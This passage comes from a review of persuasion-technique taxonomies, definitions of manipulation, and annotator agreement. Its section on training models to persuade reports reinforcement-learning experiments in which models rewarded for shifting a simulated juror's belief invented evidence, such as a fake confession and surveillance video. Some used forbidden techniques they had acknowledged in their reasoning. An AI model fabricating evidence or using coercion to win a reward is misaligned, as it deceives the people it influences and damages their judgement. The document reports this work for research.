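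The 2024 list uses "reciprocity" in yet another sense, to mean adapting to the other person's arguments or way of speaking, sometimes by repeating what they have said. "Compensation" means doing the opposite, for example answering sadness with cheerfulness. These are reasonable names for ways speakers adjust to one another, but neither involves doing favours. A chatbot that often begins by restating the user's concern would score highly on reciprocity under this list without giving the user anything. Regan's cola would come under "favor", which the list defines as doing something for someone in the hope of a return.

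In Cialdini's examples of scarcity, the receiver may miss her chance to book the last room or fly on Concorde. Chen and Yang also apply the label to the sender's need, as when someone asking for a pizza writes that he has not eaten for two days. That sentence more likely works by arousing pity than through scarcity, and an annotator using Marwell and Schmitt's list would call it altruism. Chen and Yang's example from Kiva, a loan request that expires today and still needs $650, is closer to Cialdini's meaning because the lender could lose her chance to help.

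SITT's "unavailability" is closer to the usual sense of scarcity and covers things that are hard to get or limited in time or number, such as a promotion that ends on 14 July. Surprisingly, SITT classes it as context modification, which it defines as changing how information appears while the information itself stays the same. But a closing date is new information, and a customer who learns it may sensibly decide to buy sooner. Framing, which is in the same category, fits the definition much better, because a 90 percent success rate and a 10 percent failure rate describe the same operation.

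Social proof often ends up under labels meant for evidence or trust. Chen and Yang list two earlier "social proof" labels as forerunners of credibility, but one of their examples of credibility is a borrower who has repaid two previous loans, which is a fact about her record rather than about what other lenders are doing. They give the evidence label to a Kiva sentence that mentions that someone has already joined the loan. SITT's "everyone knows it" is a clearer match for social proof because it covers appeals to the opinion or behaviour of the majority. Its example is a nightclub that creates a false queue outside, which an annotator could find in a text only if the text described it.

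The categories are even less comparable than the labels. SITT follows Cialdini in placing door-in-the-face under reciprocity, while *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* places it with foot-in-the-door under commitment and consistency. SITT puts that's-not-all under consistency, with the example of a seller who adds free shipping and a gadget to an offer. But the customer hasn't agreed to anything yet, so she has no earlier commitment to be consistent with. If two teams used these sets on the same sales calls and reported only category totals, one might find more reciprocity than the other because it counted door-in-the-face as reciprocity.

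### The charity's message under three label sets

The charity's text message gives a small example of how much the choice of labels can matter. A careful annotator might label its sentences about the neighbours, the free cards, matched giving until midnight and the £5 as follows:

| Sentence | Wang and colleagues | SemEval-2023 | Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | No clear match; perhaps credibility appeal | Appeal to popularity | "Everyone knows it" |
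| Cards | None | None | "Give to take" |
| Midnight | Donation information | Appeal to time | "Unavailability" |
| £5 | A proposition to donate, which does not count as a strategy | None | None |

The message contains one technique that clearly fits a label in the first set, two in the second and three in the third. A company measuring how much persuasion its chatbot produces could triple the figure for this message by switching from the first set to the third.

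The label set that Wang and colleagues built from appeals for a charity captures the least. None of its ten labels is for social proof, although people did mention other donors when they asked for money. Qwen3:30b later marked 191 turns in the full set of conversations as social proof. In the original labeling, such sentences had to go under credibility, personal story or another heading, or else count as no strategy.

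SITT has the opposite problem with the neighbours, because more than one of its labels could apply. "We are exceptional" covers appeals to the norms of the receiver's own group, and its example is the hotel card about guests who stayed in the same room. Neighbours are also a group the receiver belongs to, so an annotator could choose this label as well. Under the definition, the appeal should emphasise how special the group is. The charity doesn't do this, but neither does the hotel card. "Give to take" fits the charity's cards more easily, though an annotator who used it would have to trust the charity's claim that it had posted them.

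The same sentence about matched giving is labeled practical information under one set, a call to act under another and a change of context under SITT. Each label fits, because the sentence tells the receiver how the donation works, presses her to decide and makes the offer seem less available. A researcher who wanted to capture all three facts would do better to record them as separate features, as Kellermann and Cole proposed, than to look for one correct label.

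### Matching one list to another

Combining results from two label sets requires deciding which labels mean the same thing. *A misinformation playbook*, published in October 2026, does this for the 23 SemEval-2023 techniques and its own list of 48 strategies drawn from misinformation. To build that list, researchers used GPT-4o to name up to five tactics in each of 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Two researchers then reduced about 28,000 differently worded tactics to the 48 strategies.

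Of the 23 news techniques, 13 directly matched one of the researchers' own, as "appeal to popularity" did with "bandwagon effect". Seven matched partly. For example, "loaded language" concerns the choice of words, while the researchers' "emotional appeal" also covers upsetting situations described in neutral words. The other three, appeal to hypocrisy, red herring and conversation killer, had no counterpart.

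The match is much poorer in the other direction, with only 23 of the 48 strategies appearing in the comparison. Those left out include false attribution, which GPT-4o found in 23.7 percent of the claims, and cherry-picking, which it found in 20.4 percent. A detector trained on the SemEval labels would have no label for either strategy.

The text-only rule for propaganda probably explains part of this. A reader can't tell from an article alone that its author left out inconvenient figures, or that a famous doctor never said what the article attributes to her. When GPT-4o labelled a short claim as cherry-picked, it likewise had to rely on outside knowledge or a guess about what was missing. The rule can't explain every gap, though, because the SemEval set also has no equivalent for anecdotes and vivid imagery, which are easy to see in a text.

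The researchers matched the lists by comparing published definitions, and they describe the result as their own judgement. This is a good way to find out what each list covers, but it doesn't show that annotators would mark the same sentences with "appeal to popularity" as with "bandwagon effect". A label's use can come to differ from its definition, as happened with foot-in-the-door in the donation conversations. To test the matches, researchers would have to label the same texts with both sets and count how often the supposedly matching labels coincide.

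*A misinformation playbook* also sorts 21 of its strategies under six of Cialdini's principles. The researchers found no examples of reciprocity, and they suggest this is probably because reciprocity develops over an exchange between people, while their data were single claims. They put anecdotal evidence under social proof, next to the bandwagon effect, although an anecdote may concern only one person. They put cherry-picking under commitment and consistency, reasoning that it exploits people's wish to stay consistent with what they already believe.

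The homeowners who agreed to a large road-safety sign had earlier accepted a small one, but a writer can cherry-pick statistics for readers who have never made any commitment and have no opinion on the subject. The researchers report that 26.6 percent of the claims use commitment and consistency, but that total includes cherry-picking, which alone appears in 20.4 percent. Most of the total is therefore weak evidence of how often misinformation relies on people's earlier promises or actions.

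## Grouping techniques by how they treat the receiver's choice

Many philosophers and AI-safety researchers sort persuasion techniques by how free they leave the receiver to judge for herself. They would separate a real deadline, which helps her decide whether to give, from an invented one, which interferes with her decision. Most of the groupings described so far would put the two together, because an invented deadline reads exactly like a real one and may make the receiver feel the same urgency.

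### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuasion as offering someone reasons that she can think about and evaluate, and coercion as limiting her options until the only sensible one is what the coercer wants. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's definition of coercion also requires a moral judgement. As Muir and colleagues summarise it, the coercer makes an immoral proposal, such as a threat, that leaves the receiver only one conceivable option, and an unfair one. A mugger with a knife is coercing his victim under both definitions. A landlord who tells a tenant to pay the overdue rent or leave may give the tenant just as little choice, but under Wertheimer's definition this is coercion only if the demand is immoral.

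Susser and colleagues think manipulation differs from arguments and threats, which people usually notice, because it is hidden. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. One way to do this is to lie, for example by inventing a visit from a partner's mother to get the partner to clean the house. But manipulation doesn't require saying anything false. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level hopes to change what people eat without their noticing. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative, though the benefit to diners might justify it. They don't object to nutrition labels, which give diners information to consider.

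In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle objects that much everyday manipulation, such as guilt trips and peer pressure, is easy to see. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about what he wants. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried and failed to hide the strategy. That may be true of many guilt trips, but it doesn't describe nagging well, because nagging works by being noticed.

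Other definitions handle the open cases better. Some philosophers define manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or more guilt than the situation deserves. This covers a guilt trip whether or not the victim spots it, but not ordinary peer pressure, because the friends may really disapprove. Others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. This covers peer pressure but not the placement of the salad. Several philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. Their definition covers most of what people call manipulation, but it puts acts as different as lying and sulking in the same category.

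The definitions also differ on reciprocity. An earlier version of *The Ethics of Manipulation* listed doing someone a small favour before a request, so that she feels obliged, among tactics one could reasonably call manipulation. The 2026 list omits it. In Regan's experiment, Joe's cola put people under some pressure to buy raffle tickets, so it might count as manipulation under the pressure definition. It would count as hidden influence if they didn't see why Joe gave them the drink.

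### Defining manipulation by AI

Most of these definitions assume that the manipulator has an intention. Muir and colleagues point out that people can't necessarily tell whether a language model's text was meant to persuade, manipulate or coerce. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines types of model output by their content and likely effect. Rationally persuasive output is likely to influence people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to influence them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to impair their decision-making.

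The last condition is important because Cialdini's principles are mostly shortcuts that usually lead people to good decisions. A doctor who mentions her qualifications is appealing to one of these shortcuts, but under the full definition she manipulates her patient only if mentioning them is likely to make the patient's thinking worse.

El-Sayed and colleagues call damage to a person's ability to decide "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", which results from what the person then does. Good reasons can still lead to outcome harm, as when someone rightly accepts that a meal is nutritious and serves it to a child without knowing about the child's allergy. They focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

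El-Sayed and colleagues rank six groups of mechanisms by their risk of process harm. Deception and "manipulative strategies", such as threats and gaslighting, rank highest. Building trust, seeming human and changing how choices are presented rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because a sound argument can be tailored to the listener and remain sound. They say that this order "is not an exact science".

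They also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about her body in the same conversation. An annotator can label those sentences separately, but it is harder to label a single sentence that could belong in either category. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that an argument in technical language that the listener can't understand is manipulation masked as rational persuasion. The scientist's most technical testimony in the mock-jury experiment could therefore count as manipulation for jurors who could not follow it and as rational persuasion for a jury of chemists.

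### How people in Britain rated the techniques

Before asking possible receivers what they thought, Muir and colleagues built a taxonomy to suit many kinds of conversation. They searched three databases, covering psychology, linguistics and computing, and found 2,129 records. They narrowed these to 75 by screening titles and abstracts, then found 22 more articles in reference lists. After reading all 97, they rejected 63, mostly for being irrelevant or dealing with mass persuasion.

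From the remaining 34, they took techniques that appeared in more than one setting, such as family decisions, negotiations and online grooming. This gave them 42 techniques in seven categories: rapport and liking, negotiating, appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, appeals to authority, social proof, and pressure. Some of the 25 people in a pilot study did not understand "concede an argument" and "withdraw a claim", so the main study used the other 40.

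The team recruited 182 people in the United Kingdom and excluded 18 who gave the same score throughout, leaving 164. Participants imagined that someone wanted them to do something they might be reluctant to do, such as hand over money, work for free or steal from an employer. Guided by dictionary definitions, they rated each technique on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also used seven-point scales to rate how harmful and effective the technique seemed, how much choice it would leave them, and how easily they could detect the persuader's intentions.

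Presenting logical reasons had the lowest average on the first scale, at 1.92, and threats had the highest, at 6.60. Techniques that share a principle were often far apart:

| Principle | Milder technique | Harsher technique |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Exchanging favours: 3.33 | Making the receiver feel indebted: 4.86 |
| Social proof | Referring to social norms: 3.50 | Applying peer pressure: 4.87 |
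| Authority | Referring to personal credentials: 3.04 | Referring to a superior: 4.76 |

This is a serious problem for judging a chatbot by counting the principles it uses, because a total for authority would combine appeals to a qualification with appeals to a boss's demands. Researchers who separated expertise from rank, calling the first soft and the second harsh, had made much the same distinction as these participants.

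Some of the differences may come from how the researchers described the techniques. "Peer pressure" contains the word "pressure", and "make receiver feel indebted" describes an effect on the receiver, while "exchange favours" describes only what two people do. A better test would show participants actual messages and ask them to judge how much pressure each one applied.

The team then used cluster analysis, which groups similar ratings, on the scores for influence, harm and covertness. The best solution had two clusters, although the philosophical definitions would suggest three. The researchers named the clusters "Persuasion", which contained 54 percent of the ratings, and "Manipulative-Coercion", which contained the rest. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to "Persuasion" and twelve to "Manipulative-Coercion". Ratings of the other ten, including exchanging favours, referring to social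 norms and making an emotional plea, were split too evenly to assign those techniques to either cluster.

This doesn't prove that people see no difference between manipulation and coercion. The main scale placed manipulation midway between persuasion and coercion, so a technique that half the participants called persuasion and half called coercion would have averaged 4, the score for manipulation. Participants may have split in a similar way over simply making a request, which averaged 3.52 and produced more disagreement than any other technique.

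The clusters also leave out choice, because it did little to separate the ratings. Muir and colleagues report no significant correlation between the influence scale and lack of choice (−0.11). However, they appear to have calculated this across the 164 people, which would mean only that people who gave higher scores on one scale did not tend to give higher scores on the other. Across the average scores of the 40 techniques, the correlation is about 0.67, so people generally expected less choice from techniques they rated closer to coercion. There were exceptions, such as stating contractual terms, where people expected the least choice of all, even less than under threats, although a person may have signed the contract freely.

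The covertness scores were the reverse of what the researchers had predicted from theory. On a scale where 7 meant completely hidden intentions, being friendly and helpful scored 5.06, humour 4.75 and threats 1.71. Someone making a threat usually has to say what they want, whereas a friendly stranger could want anything. Muir and colleagues warn that a romance scammer may begin with jokes and personal stories and ask for money only later, so a technique that seems harmless on its own can prepare the way for a harmful one.

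These results count against using secrecy to tell manipulation from persuasion, but the imagined situation may have exaggerated the pattern. Participants knew that the persuader was after money, free labour or help with a crime, which would make friendliness look like a way to hide that aim. Arguments were less affected, since presenting logical reasons scored 3.54, near the middle of the scale. Participants also expected to keep a fair amount of choice even when threatened, but someone facing a real threat might feel differently. The tenth of participants who most disliked being influenced rated the techniques as more harmful and more covert than the tenth who minded it least.

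### Training models to persuade

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* uses a similar division to study what language models learn when training rewards them for changing beliefs. It sorts its 42 techniques into 31 "aligned" ones, which a model may use, and 11 "misaligned" ones. Four of the misaligned techniques are distortive: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive and include threats, making someone dependent, impersonating an authority, and "belief coercion", which means dictating what the receiver ought to believe.

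The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes the highest-scoring responses more likely. In the games made from old London trials, the model being trained played the prosecutor for three rounds. Another model played a juror and gave a probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's score was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but its score did not depend on honesty.

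After 100 training steps, both prosecutors were much more persuasive. When the juror began with a 10 percent belief in guilt, both models raised it by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one. The number of different misaligned techniques per game grew by more than a quarter, and invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion increased the most. In one theft trial, the prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, although the trials in the collection took place between 1674 and 1913.

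Making things up probably worked better because the juror's instructions described the prosecutor's evidence as "always true", which gave the juror little reason to doubt the confession. A real juror, or a customer who can look something up, might trust the sender less after a false claim. Honest techniques could also work, since an analysis of 8,800 games associated logical appeals with larger rises in belief, as it did misrepresentation and false information. The score did not favor either kind of technique.

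The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise their own inventions by showing successive versions of each model the same invented claims and asking whether the claims were true. Versions with more training accepted more of them, so at least some of the inventions seem to have been errors rather than deliberate lies. The juror was misled either way, which supports El-Sayed and colleagues' decision to define manipulative output without considering the model's intent.

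Before training, telling the models which techniques to avoid reduced the number of misaligned techniques per game by 6.2 percent for the smaller model and 13.8 percent for the larger. Fine-tuning them on examples of acceptable arguments reduced the number further. But when the researchers then rewarded the models only for changing beliefs, both soon went back to misaligned techniques. In some games, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning which techniques were forbidden but still used them in its argument.

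Subtracting points for each misaligned technique worked better. After 200 steps with this penalty and the list of forbidden techniques, the smaller model used 56.7 percent fewer misaligned techniques and the larger used 55.3 percent fewer. When the models first learned from acceptable arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the reductions were 72.1 and 60.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive techniques, while distortive ones were harder to remove. Training the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at it but hardly changed how many misaligned techniques they used.

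The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. Without GPT-5.4-mini's examples, training with the penalty increased the average rise in the juror's belief by only about a quarter. Rewarding belief alone, with simpler instructions, had increased it by about three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger. With the examples, training under the penalty increased it by 31 percent for the smaller model and 48.5 percent for the larger, so a better starting point recovered some of the loss.

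The same model played the juror and decided which techniques each argument contained, so the prosecutors may have learned wording that it failed to mark. People reviewed its decisions about techniques in 30 games, including some played by models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95 percent of those decisions. Missed techniques therefore probably don't explain the whole reduction.

### What counts as an acceptable technique

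How much comfort to take from these reductions depends on which techniques the researchers chose to allow. The three classifications disagree about several common ones:

| Technique | El-Sayed and colleagues: risk of process harm | Muir and colleagues: average rating | *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what most people do | Higher | 3.50, for social norms | Aligned, if accurate and beneficial |
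| Making someone feel guilty | Higher | 4.49 | Aligned |
| Paying compliments | Intermediate | 3.64 | Aligned |
| Mentioning scarcity | Not listed | 3.29 | Aligned |
| Making threats | Higher | 6.60 | Coercive |

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment* requires social proof to be accurate by definition. This works in the courtroom games because the model that marks techniques has the evidence. An annotator reading the charity's text message has no evidence that two thousand neighbours gave, and if she assumed they had, she would miss an invented figure, which is the most important case to catch.

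Whether a message is "beneficial" is harder to judge than whether it is accurate. A donation may benefit a stranger but leave the donor short of money, and the definition doesn't specify whose benefit counts. Even if it did, nobody could apply the label until they knew what happened after the message, whereas the message is already accurate or inaccurate when the charity sends it.

El-Sayed and colleagues, by contrast, count too much as manipulation. One of their manipulative strategies, "social conformity pressure", includes statements about what most people do, whether or not the statements are true. Susser and colleagues similarly count telling people what others have decided as a way to exploit a bias. But a true statement of that kind can be useful evidence, such as when someone choosing a plumber learns that most of the street has hired the same one. It puts pressure on the listener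 only if it implies that people will disapprove of a different choice.

The list of aligned techniques is also permissive. It includes appeals to guilt, which Muir's participants rated as slightly past manipulation, toward coercion. It also includes priming, described as "subtle, often unconscious", although philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence treat this kind of influence as a standard example. Pressing someone to decide quickly counts as aligned too, even if the deadline isn't real. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by replacing threats with appeals to guilt. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty reduced fabrication and coercive language, but weaker evidence that it left the juror freer to judge.

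### Truth and circumstances

One could object that harm depends on the facts and not on the technique, as with the real and invented deadlines. Noggle also allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she plans to do is seriously immoral. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply to Susser and colleagues that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology causes people to lose autonomy. Muir's ratings don't provide such a test, because they record what people expect a technique to do to them.

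Defenders can answer that some techniques include the harmful fact in their definitions. A false promise is always false, and a threat always attaches a penalty to refusing. Participants in Muir's study also agreed more closely about threats than about any other technique. El-Sayed and colleagues add that damaging someone's judgement makes a bad decision more likely, even if that person decides well this time. A developer can therefore have good reason to stop a chatbot from making users doubt their own sanity, even without knowing what each user will do.

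This answer is convincing for threats and lies, but much less so for favours, deadlines and appeals to what other people do. These make up a large part of persuasion research, and each can help or mislead the receiver. An annotator could label the technique from the wording and record separately whether the claim is true and what the receiver would lose by refusing. The charity's midnight deadline would then get the same label whether or not the matching donor existed, and a regulator could check the separate record to see whether the charity had lied.

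## Whether people and models can apply the labels consistently

Two annotators working from the same definitions may label the charity's midnight deadline differently, one as scarcity and the other as practical information. If such disagreements are common, the number of scarcity appeals found in a chatbot's messages depends on who labels them. Researchers measure agreement by giving the same texts to two people, two models, or a person and a model, and comparing the labels.

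### How researchers measure agreement

The obvious measure is the share of messages on which two annotators make the same decision, but this is misleading when a technique is rare. Suppose two people read 100 messages, looking for appeals to scarcity, with these results:

| | Second annotator marks it | Second annotator doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator marks it | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator doesn't | 5 | 85 |

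They agree on 90 of the 100 messages. But each of them marked 10 percent, so if they had marked messages at random, they would both have marked about 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) and both have skipped about 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). Luck alone would produce 82 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that, as a share of how far they could have got:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

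A kappa of 1 means annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for larger groups of annotators and for texts with several labels.

Researchers have no single standard for a good score. *Cross-lingual Opinions and Emotions Mining in Comparable Documents* (2025) reports that Krippendorff rejected anything below 0.67, but adds that how to interpret a score depends on the task. Many papers use a more lenient scale from 1977, on which the 0.44 in the example above counts as "moderate", even though the annotators agreed on only 5 of the 15 messages that at least one of them marked.

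When researchers treat one set of labels as correct and test a model against it, they usually report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct marks that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. If the first annotator's marks were the answer key, the second annotator's precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.5. A model that marked all 100 messages would have perfect recall but an F1 of about 0.18.

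When a study covers many techniques, researchers also have to combine the scores. Macro-averaging calculates a score for each technique and takes the mean, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. Micro-averaging calculates one score from all the decisions pooled together, so common techniques count more.

Pooling can also inflate kappa. Suppose two annotators never read the messages, and each marks one technique on a random 70 percent of them and another on a random 1 percent. Their kappa for each technique would be about zero, but pooling the decisions across both techniques would give a kappa of about 0.52, because both annotators mark the first technique often and the second rarely.

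### Agreement between people

Annotators can agree fairly well on a short list of labels if they practise together. The four research assistants who labelled the Save the Children conversations for Wang and colleagues reached an alpha above 0.70 on every label, after revising the definitions together and doing two rounds of practice on just five conversations. Each then labelled a share of the remaining conversations alone, so their agreement on those is unknown.

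Studies of propaganda report similar figures. For *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), two people labelled posts that mix languages and reached an alpha of 0.76. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), which describes a competition with 22 techniques found in memes, reports 0.83 for its first annotator. But that figure compares that annotator's labels with the final, consolidated ones, which drew on the annotators' work. Two people working separately would probably agree less. The paper describes the annotators' agreement as "moderate to substantial", which suggests others scored lower than the first.

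Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (*Spontaneous Persuasion*, 2026) used the 2024 list of 40 techniques to study ordinary conversations with chatbots. Two experts labelled 53 chatbot responses, with a kappa of 0.847 micro-averaged and 0.597 macro-averaged. They evidently agreed much better on the common techniques than on many of the others. For 65 Reddit comments written by people, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.912 and 0.906.

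This could mean that chatbot text is harder to label, but the two samples contain only 118 items in total. According to the paper, the figures also come from discussions in which the experts resolved their disagreements, so two people who had not discussed the labels would probably do worse.

### Agreement between models, and with people

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested five language models on the 746 dialogues that 11 experts had labelled with SITT. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.45 on the nine categories and 0.31 on the 58 techniques in the Polish dialogues. It never correctly identified 11 of the techniques in Polish, or 14 in English.

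Claude's recall on the Polish categories was 0.34, so it missed about two-thirds of what the experts had marked. About 35 percent of the categories it named, and 57 percent of the techniques, were ones the experts had not marked. These figures don't support the researchers' description of the models as cautious but highly accurate when they do find something, or their suggestion that this would protect people from unjustified accusations of manipulation.

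Some of those techniques may actually have been in the dialogues. Each expert looked for techniques in only two categories, and dialogues were assigned to experts based on GPT-4o's first guess at their categories. If GPT-4o missed a category, there might have been no expert checking for its techniques, and a model that correctly found one would have lost points. The models also had to name a category before they were shown its techniques, so missing a category ruled out every correct answer in it. The 0.31 may therefore understate how well Claude could recognise the techniques.

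*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* compared three models (Qwen3:30b, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4) on all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns in the donation conversations. The models agreed better when the choice was broader:

| Decision | Kappa between pairs of models | All three gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which technique or conversation label | 0.38 to 0.54 | 34.1% |
| Which category | 0.44 to 0.62 | 47.5% |
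| Persuasion or ordinary conversation | 0.66 to 0.75 | Not given |

Labels for guilt induction can vary widely between models. Qwen found guilt induction in 104 conversations, Mistral in 35 and Phi-4 in 36. All three found it in only 16 conversations, 14 percent of those that at least one model flagged. In 63 conversations, Qwen was the only model to find it.

The researchers also compared their labels with the labels that research assistants had given 300 of the conversations. The two label sets differ, so the researchers reduced both to three groups: appeals, questions and everything else. Kappa was still only 0.507, lower than the models' agreement with each other on whether a turn was persuasion at all. That comparison is imperfect because one measure uses three groups and the other two, but the models may share a way of classifying these conversations that differs from the research assistants'.

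### Why annotators disagree

Many disagreements come from overlapping definitions. An expert who reviewed 100 of the model's labels for *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* rejected 16, mostly because the model had chosen a label similar to the right one, such as "emotional appeal" instead of "empathy appeal". In one of the paper's examples of guilt induction, a persuader says that children are dying of hunger every minute and asks whether the other person wants to help stop it, which another reader could reasonably call an appeal to empathy. Each model could give a turn only one label, so when a turn contained several techniques, two models that labelled different ones counted as disagreeing even if both were right.

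Shorter lists have the same problem. Wang and colleagues give "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today" as an example of a logical appeal. Pride is an emotion, and an annotator using Marwell and Schmitt's list would probably call the sentence "positive self-feeling". In the sample conversation, the persuader explains that people can sponsor a child and adds, "You choose the location." The label is "credibility appeal", although "donation information" seems to fit at least as well.

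Rare labels cause a different problem, because annotators get little practice with them and a single decision can change the agreement score. In the posts that mix languages, the annotators found 693 cases of loaded language but only 4 of bandwagon. If two people each apply a label to four posts out of 1,000 and agree on three, their kappa is about 0.75, but if they agree on two, it is about 0.50. The alpha of 0.76 for the whole label set is therefore very weak evidence of how consistently the annotators applied the bandwagon label.

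Models have the same shortage of examples. *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), an entry in the competition with 23 techniques, describes a dataset of 26,663 paragraphs in six languages, with no examples of some techniques in some languages. A model can't learn from this data what those techniques look like in those languages, and researchers can't use it to test whether the model recognises them there.

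Sometimes the evidence for a label is not in the text. The five SITT models did worst on context modification, with an average F1 of 0.07, and also had trouble with consistency. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest that people fill in the missing circumstances from what they know of life. That may be so, but this is also a kind of guessing, and two annotators may guess differently. The team acknowledges as a limitation that it held no session for annotators to settle their uncertainties.

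Claude's best score in the Polish dialogues suggests that the missing facts matter. It was 0.8, for the "birthday effect", a technique that depends on kind gestures someone has enjoyed earlier in the day. The researchers had told GPT-4o to start each invented example with the context, so some of the dialogues may have described those gestures.

The number of labels also affects agreement. *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts, reports an average kappa of 0.81 between pairs of annotators who chose among three sentiments, and 0.71 when they chose among five emotions. But merging labels improves agreement only if annotators confuse the labels being merged. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, emotional and empathy appeals belong to the same category, so a model that confuses them still gets the category right. The models also often disagreed about whether an appeal was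 rational or based on credibility, and the categories don't remove that disagreement because they keep the two apart.

A short list of strategies doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) had five models score arguments on six persuasion strategies and measured their agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close scores. Among four of the models, 21 of the 36 comparisons fell between 0.2 and 0.4, and 14 were higher. The fifth, OpenAI's o3, agreed even less with the rest. The paper presents these results as support for the method's reliability, which is generous when most of the kappa values are below 0.4. The results also don't show that o3 was wrong, because its scores could still be closer than the other models' to those a careful person would give.

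### Checking a label is easier than choosing one

Several studies report higher figures that come from a different kind of test. Instead of having a second person label the texts without seeing the first set of labels, they show someone the labels and ask whether they are correct:

- The expert who reviewed 100 turns for *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* accepted 84 percent of the labels.
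- *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to mark Cialdini's six principles, and human evaluators judged 87.3 percent of its labels correct.
- Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had ChatGPT-4o label sentences with the 2024 list. One of the researchers checked 210 of them and found 88 percent correct.

These checks can catch a model that labels badly, but they make agreement look higher than it is. A checker who sees the sentence about feeling proud with the label "self-feeling appeal" will probably accept it, but she would probably also have accepted "emotional appeal". Two annotators who chose those labels separately would have counted as disagreeing. Seeing a label first may also persuade the checker that it fits. And if she reviews only the techniques that a model has marked, she can't count the ones it missed.

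In the donation study, the expert accepted 84 percent of the labels they reviewed, but the three models all chose the same label for only 34.1 percent of turns. Three-way agreement is a stricter test, but much of the gap probably comes from turns where more than one label is defensible. The researchers describe the expert's review as verification and recommend a blind evaluation with several annotators. Their sample also had to cover all 36 techniques the model had used, so it averaged fewer than three turns per technique.

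In a similar check of SITT's human labels, three specialists reviewed at least a tenth of each annotator's work and found between 73 and 100 percent of it correct, with an average of 87 percent. The models were scored against these labels, so even a model that applied every definition perfectly would have lost some points.

### Newer models

The models in the SITT test date from 2024 and 2025, and at least one later model has labelled persuasion strategies about as consistently as people do. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two of the researchers separately labelled the persuasion strategies in 100 items, with a micro-averaged kappa of 0.660. GPT-5.1 agreed with one of them at 0.735 and with the other at 0.570, so it disagreed with them about as much as they disagreed with each other. These scores aren't directly comparable with SITT's F1, because the texts, labels and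 measures all differ, but they suggest that a better model would not have scored much higher on this task, since no model can match both people where they disagree.

GPT-5.1 agreed more closely with another model, GLM-5.2, at 0.817 across the whole collection. Models trained on similar text may choose the same one of two overlapping labels even when it is wrong, so this agreement doesn't prove that the two models were more accurate than the people.

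Smaller, cheaper models can differ in how many persuasion techniques they mark. When Poungpeth and colleagues chose a model to label their 6,000 conversations, GPT-5 mini marked more techniques than the experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked fewer. The team then asked for up to three techniques per response and counted an answer as correct if either expert had given it. Gemini did best under these lenient rules, with a precision of only 58.3 percent. The team's other measure, accuracy@3, was 98.1 percent, but measures of that name usually require only one of the three answers to be right, which is easy when one technique appears in most responses.

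### Which groupings are easiest to apply

These results support the machine-learning researchers' rule that an annotator should be able to choose a label from the text alone. The models in the SITT test performed worst when a label depended on the situation or on what someone had said or done before. That is a problem for classifications based on psychological process and for Cialdini's principle of consistency, which depends on an earlier commitment.

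Long lists of tactics work worst when each text can have only one label, because many of the tactics are similar. They are easier to defend if annotators can mark several techniques in the same text and researchers report agreement for each technique. The 87.3 percent figure for Cialdini's six principles is not enough to show whether a short list would work better, because it comes from checking labels that a model had already assigned.

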